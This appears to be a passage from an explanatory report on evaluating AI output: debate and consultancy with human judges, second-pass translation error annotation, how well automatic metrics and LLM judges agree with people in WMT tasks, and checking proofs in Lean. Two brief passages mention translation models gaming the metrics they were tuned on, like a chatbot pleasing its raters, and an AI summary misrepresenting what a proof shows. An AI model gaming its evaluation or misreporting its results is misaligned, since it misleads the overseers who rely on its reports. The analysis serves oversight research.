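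The arguments made people less trusting. On average, participants who hadn't seen them multiplied their odds on the model's answer by about five after the conversation, compared with about three for those who had. Those who had seen them were also significantly more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. Their stated probabilities were somewhat less accurate overall, because the model was right three times out of four and trusting it was usually correct.

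A debate could therefore be worth having even if it doesn't raise average accuracy. Someone who checks an AI's advice on drug doses may accept several unnecessary second opinions to catch one dangerous mistake.

How good debate looks also depends on what researchers compare it with. Several studies compared it with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that the researchers assign. The assigned answer is right half the time, so a judge who always agrees with the consultant scores 50 percent. According to Recchia and colleagues, a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate.

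Such a consultant is a weak baseline, because a real assistant normally argues for the answer it rates most likely. A judge who always agrees with that assistant is as accurate as the assistant. Kenton and colleagues compared debate with this fairer baseline in 2024, using weak language models as judges. Debate had no consistent advantage. It made judges more accurate when the stronger model was wrong and less accurate when the stronger model was right. Recchia and colleagues found a similar benefit with human judges, but no loss when the model was right.

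A critique usually gives the judge a list of faults in one piece of work, which is less than a debate provides. It can be very effective if the critic knows where the fault is. In the Last Translation Benchmark, people judged machine translations more harshly once they had rules from contributors who already knew the machines' mistakes, but language models mostly failed to find such problems on their own. A critic with the same blind spots as the translator would presumably miss the same mistakes, and the judge might take the lack of criticism as a sign that the translation is good.

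### A second look at translation errors

In translation, the same idea means giving a professional a first list of errors to correct. *MQM Re-Annotation*, a paper written entirely by Google researchers, had professional translators review completed MQM annotations of news translations from WMT 2023. The reviewers could delete or change any marked error and add new ones. They didn't know whether the first list came from themselves, another translator or one of two automatic systems, built on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro.

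The first figure in each cell is for Chinese to English and the second is for English to German. The last column is approximate because the author calculated it from the other figures and the finding that people marked 2.7 times as many errors in a first pass as the automatic systems did.

| Source of the first list | Errors deleted | Errors changed | Errors added | Final number, relative to one translator's first pass |
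|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same translator | 10.9% / 10.2% | 7.8% / 6.4% | 30.1% / 41.0% | 119% / 131% |
| Another translator | 25.3% / 20.9% | 12.8% / 11.7% | 59.2% / 54.6% | 134% / 134% |
| Automatic system | 28.7% / 24.9% | 23.3% / 27.6% | 173.8% / 202.1% | 91% / 103% |

Translators who reviewed their own MQM annotations found 30 to 41 percent more errors, so a second look is enough to find many of the errors missing from an ordinary annotation. Reviewing a colleague's annotations uncovered slightly more errors than reviewing their own.

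Adding marks doesn't necessarily improve an annotation, so the researchers checked whether separate raters agreed more after the second pass. They measured how often two sets of annotations agreed on which of two translations was better, or that they were equal. When both sets had been through a second pass, one by the same translator and the other by a colleague, agreement rose from 52.6 to 56.6 percent for Chinese to English and from 57.2 to 65.9 percent for English to German.

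The automatic lists didn't lead translators to mark many more errors than they would have found alone. But the resulting annotations generally agreed better with the second-pass human annotations used as the standard. Annotating with the lists also took 12 percent less time than starting from scratch for Chinese to English, and 2 percent less for English to German. A second human pass finds more errors but takes more work.

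Reviewers may also accept a false error because it is already on the suggested list. To measure this, the researchers took one document in each language pair and marked a random word or two in every segment as a major error, avoiding anything the three original translators had marked. Reviewers left 12.8 percent of these false errors unchanged for Chinese to English and 24.8 percent for English to German. The median reviewer kept far fewer (8.8 and 13.5 percent), but one English to German reviewer kept 78.8 percent.

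Such mistakes could matter in a parity test. A major error carries a five-point penalty. If a tool marked one false major error in every segment of one competitor's translations, and reviewers kept 24.8 percent of them, that competitor would lose about 1.2 points per segment. The best human translation led the best machine by 1.3 points in Freitag and colleagues' German data. A real tool would make mistakes about both competitors, so the harm would come from making more of them about one.

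The choice of tool matters too. The two systems in the Google study marked too few errors, but a careful reviewer can add the missing ones. Kanojia and colleagues found that xCOMET, another automatic metric, flagged 6.77 errors per paragraph where a human annotator had marked 0.72, and often rated minor errors as major or critical. A translator who started from that list would spend most of the time deleting, and the risk of anchoring would be greater.

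### Automatic judges that agree with people

A tester could also have a metric or language model score the translations instead of people. Researchers usually assess an automatic judge by how well its scores agree with human ones. To give those results an upper limit, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, assessed human annotators in the same way. The best metrics often ranked as high as the annotators or higher.

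This is less impressive than it sounds, because a metric can agree with people more than people agree with each other without being a better judge. Suppose each rater's score is the sum of a part that all raters share, with variance 1, and an independent personal part, with variance s². The correlations are then

between two raters: 1 / (1 + s²)

between a rater and a metric that predicts the shared part exactly: 1 / √(1 + s²).

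If s² is 1, two raters correlate at 0.50, while the metric correlates with each of them at 0.71. The metric's correlation is higher because its scores don't include any one rater's individual variation. But the part of the scores that raters share includes any mistakes they have in common. If they all reward literal translations or overlook the same omissions, a metric that does the same will score as high as possible on agreement.

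*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compares 48 automatic judges with human scores. The first results column in the table shows how well a judge ranks whole translation systems, and the second shows how well it ranks different translations of the same segment. Both measures run from 0 to 1, and guessing gives about 0.5 on the first.

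| Automatic judge | What it reads | Ranking systems | Ranking translations of a segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Source and translation | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | Source and translation | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| chrF | Translation and human reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| Sentinel-cand | Translation only | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Sentinel-src | Source only | 0.509 | 0.193 |

Language models were the best judges of whole translation systems but did badly on single segments, probably because averaging over many segments cancels much of their noise. Lavie and colleagues call it surprising that the models did worse on segments than chrF, an old metric that just counts the character sequences a translation shares with the human one. The texts were longer and harder than in earlier years and covered more languages, but the researchers couldn't say which change was responsible.

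The Sentinel judges are meant to expose weaknesses in the test. Sentinel-cand scores translations without the source, so it can't check their accuracy, yet on single segments it agreed with human raters about as well as GPT-4.1 did. A judge can therefore reach that level of agreement without comparing the translation with its source. High agreement is more informative on whole systems, where Sentinel-cand was only a little better than guessing.

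Models that are cheaper to run can also judge whole systems well. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues report that system-level scores from open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters correlated better with human judgments than scores from traditional neural metrics.

Judges that use a human reference can also be misled by errors in that reference. Kim and colleagues deliberately corrupted references and checked whether metrics gave the same machine translation a lower score, as they should when it no longer matches the reference. Replaced names were the hardest change to detect, as when "Vicente Siso's painting" became Pablo Picasso's. With the wrong name in the reference, xCOMET raised its score in 27 percent of cases and MetricX in 23 percent. Among nine translation systems, such errors could reverse the order of up to 8 of the 36 possible pairs.

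### An automatic judge that preferred post-editing

In 2026, an automatic judge called FACET and WMT's human raters judged human translations very differently. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, built FACET by using one small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for three separate checks. The model reads only the translated segment to check fluency, the segment and its source to check accuracy, and the whole translated document to check consistency. It gives each error a severity from 1 to 4, and the score is minus the sum of the severities, so errors of 2, 1 and 3 give −6.

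FACET ranked post-edited human translation first or second in every language pair that had it, with a mean rank of 1.3. Its mean rank for human translation from scratch was 13.3, behind 11 machine systems. The two averages mostly cover different languages, but the gap also appears in the two pairs that had both kinds of human translation. In Czech to German and Czech to Vietnamese, post-editing came first and translation from scratch came 15th.

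The human raters instead gave translation from scratch the highest average score of all the entries. Kim and colleagues suggest two reasons why FACET scored post-edited translations higher. FACET may give higher scores to polished text, and a post-edited text is more polished than a first draft. It may also give higher scores to translations that follow the structure of the source, as post-edited machine output tends to, and mark down the freer choices of someone working from scratch. Crowd workers have also preferred literal translations.

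A third possible explanation is that, for spoken material, the human raters had the video but FACET had only the transcript. If the transcript got a word wrong and the translator correctly translated what the speaker said, FACET could count that as a mistranslation. Rerunning FACET on corrected transcripts would show how much this matters.

FACET's consistency check, which should help it detect when a name changes partway through a document, had almost no effect. It changed the scores of about 10 percent of segments but not the ranking of systems. The model tracked recurring names and terms poorly in long documents, so an automatic judge may not use the extra context it is given.

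### Choosing between good candidates

Developers also use automatic judges to pick the best of several translations, which is harder than telling good systems from bad ones. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, 2026) tested judges on this task, using about 200 texts for English to Chinese and about 200 for English to Russian. For each text, they randomly chose eight translations from WMT's 2025 contest and compared the judges' rankings with the human scores.

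The best standard metric reached a Kendall's tau of only 0.05 for Chinese and 0.09 for Russian, where 0 means no relationship with the human ranking. For Chinese, its top-ranked option matched the human raters' favourite 14 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for a random choice.

Language models did much better when they compared the translations in pairs. The best reached 0.23 for Chinese and 0.31 for Russian. If there were no ties, these scores would mean agreeing with the human raters on the order of about 62 and 65 percent of pairs, compared with 53 and 54 percent for the best metric. Human scores are noisy, so even a perfect judge would fall well short of 100 percent.

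Some pairwise judges give a different verdict when the two translations swap places. For Chinese, Gemini 2.5 Flash did this on 51 percent of pairs, and the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash on about 13 percent. Wu and colleagues had the model judge each pair in both orders and combined the results, which removes a consistent preference for one position but doubles the number of calls to the model.

Kanojia and colleagues picked their contest entry with automatic metrics. On earlier human ratings, the three metrics they tested had agreed with people on only 56 to 58 percent of pairs. Their first method, which combined two metrics, also made an error that any reader would notice. Of 198 documents that were supposed to be in Kazakh, it chose 54 in the wrong language, nearly all Russian, because the metrics had scored fluent Russian above correct Kazakh.

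A program that only identifies languages solved that problem, but the metrics were still poor measures of translation quality. TranslateGemma, an open translation model, got the best average score from MetricX. Human raters gave its documents in the final entry an average of 54.1 out of 100, compared with 80.9 for those from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 79.0 for those from GPT-5.5.

Where the entry used a specialised open model such as TranslateGemma, it scored 14 to 17 points below the strongest competing systems on the same segments, so harder documents don't explain the gap. Where it used Gemini or GPT-5.5, it was within about two points of them. One possible cause is that developers tune translation models on the same kinds of metrics. The models would then learn to produce output that scores well on the metric, much as a chatbot can learn to please its human raters, and the metric would be least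 reliable on those models' output.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics offers a check that doesn't depend on anyone's preference or on the author's reputation. In a language such as Lean, an author writes a theorem as a precise formal statement and its proof as code. The computer accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results.

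A sign error is hard to spot in a long manuscript but easy for a proof checker such as Lean to catch. If a step needs +x and the previous line gives −x, Lean rejects the step. People would still have to notice a wrong sign in the theorem's statement, because Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

The formal statement can also differ from the intended one in less obvious ways. Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 when working with them. Suppose a mathematician wants to show that two natural numbers a and b are equal and writes the claim as a − b = 0. The two claims are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, but in Lean a − b = 0 is also true when a is smaller than b. The computer could therefore accept a valid proof that doesn't show the numbers are equal.

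A theorem can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. The statement "every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square" has a valid proof, because no even prime is greater than 2. In advanced mathematics, it may take an expert to notice that a theorem's conditions can never all hold.

A reader of a formal proof therefore has to check the statement and every definition it depends on, but not the steps of the proof. This is usually far less work, since a theorem that takes a few lines to state may need thousands of lines to prove. The reader can test an unfamiliar definition by checking it against known cases. A definition of "prime", for example, should include 7 and exclude 9. Lean can also list the axioms that a proof relies on, which would reveal an extra assumption or a placeholder for a skipped step.

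If an AI system writes the manuscript, the formal statement and the proof, a person also has to confirm that the manuscript and the code make the same claim, because a misleading summary could cite a correct proof of a weaker claim. The computer also can't decide whether a result is new, properly credits earlier work or was worth proving.

Parts of a translation can be checked exactly, though nothing equivalent to a full proof exists for the whole. WMT's organisers supply a program that counts the markup tags in a translated web page or software file and rejects the file if the number differs from the number in the source. All 1,187 structured documents in Kanojia and colleagues' entry passed. The program checks only the count, so it would also accept a page with the right number of tags around the wrong sentences.
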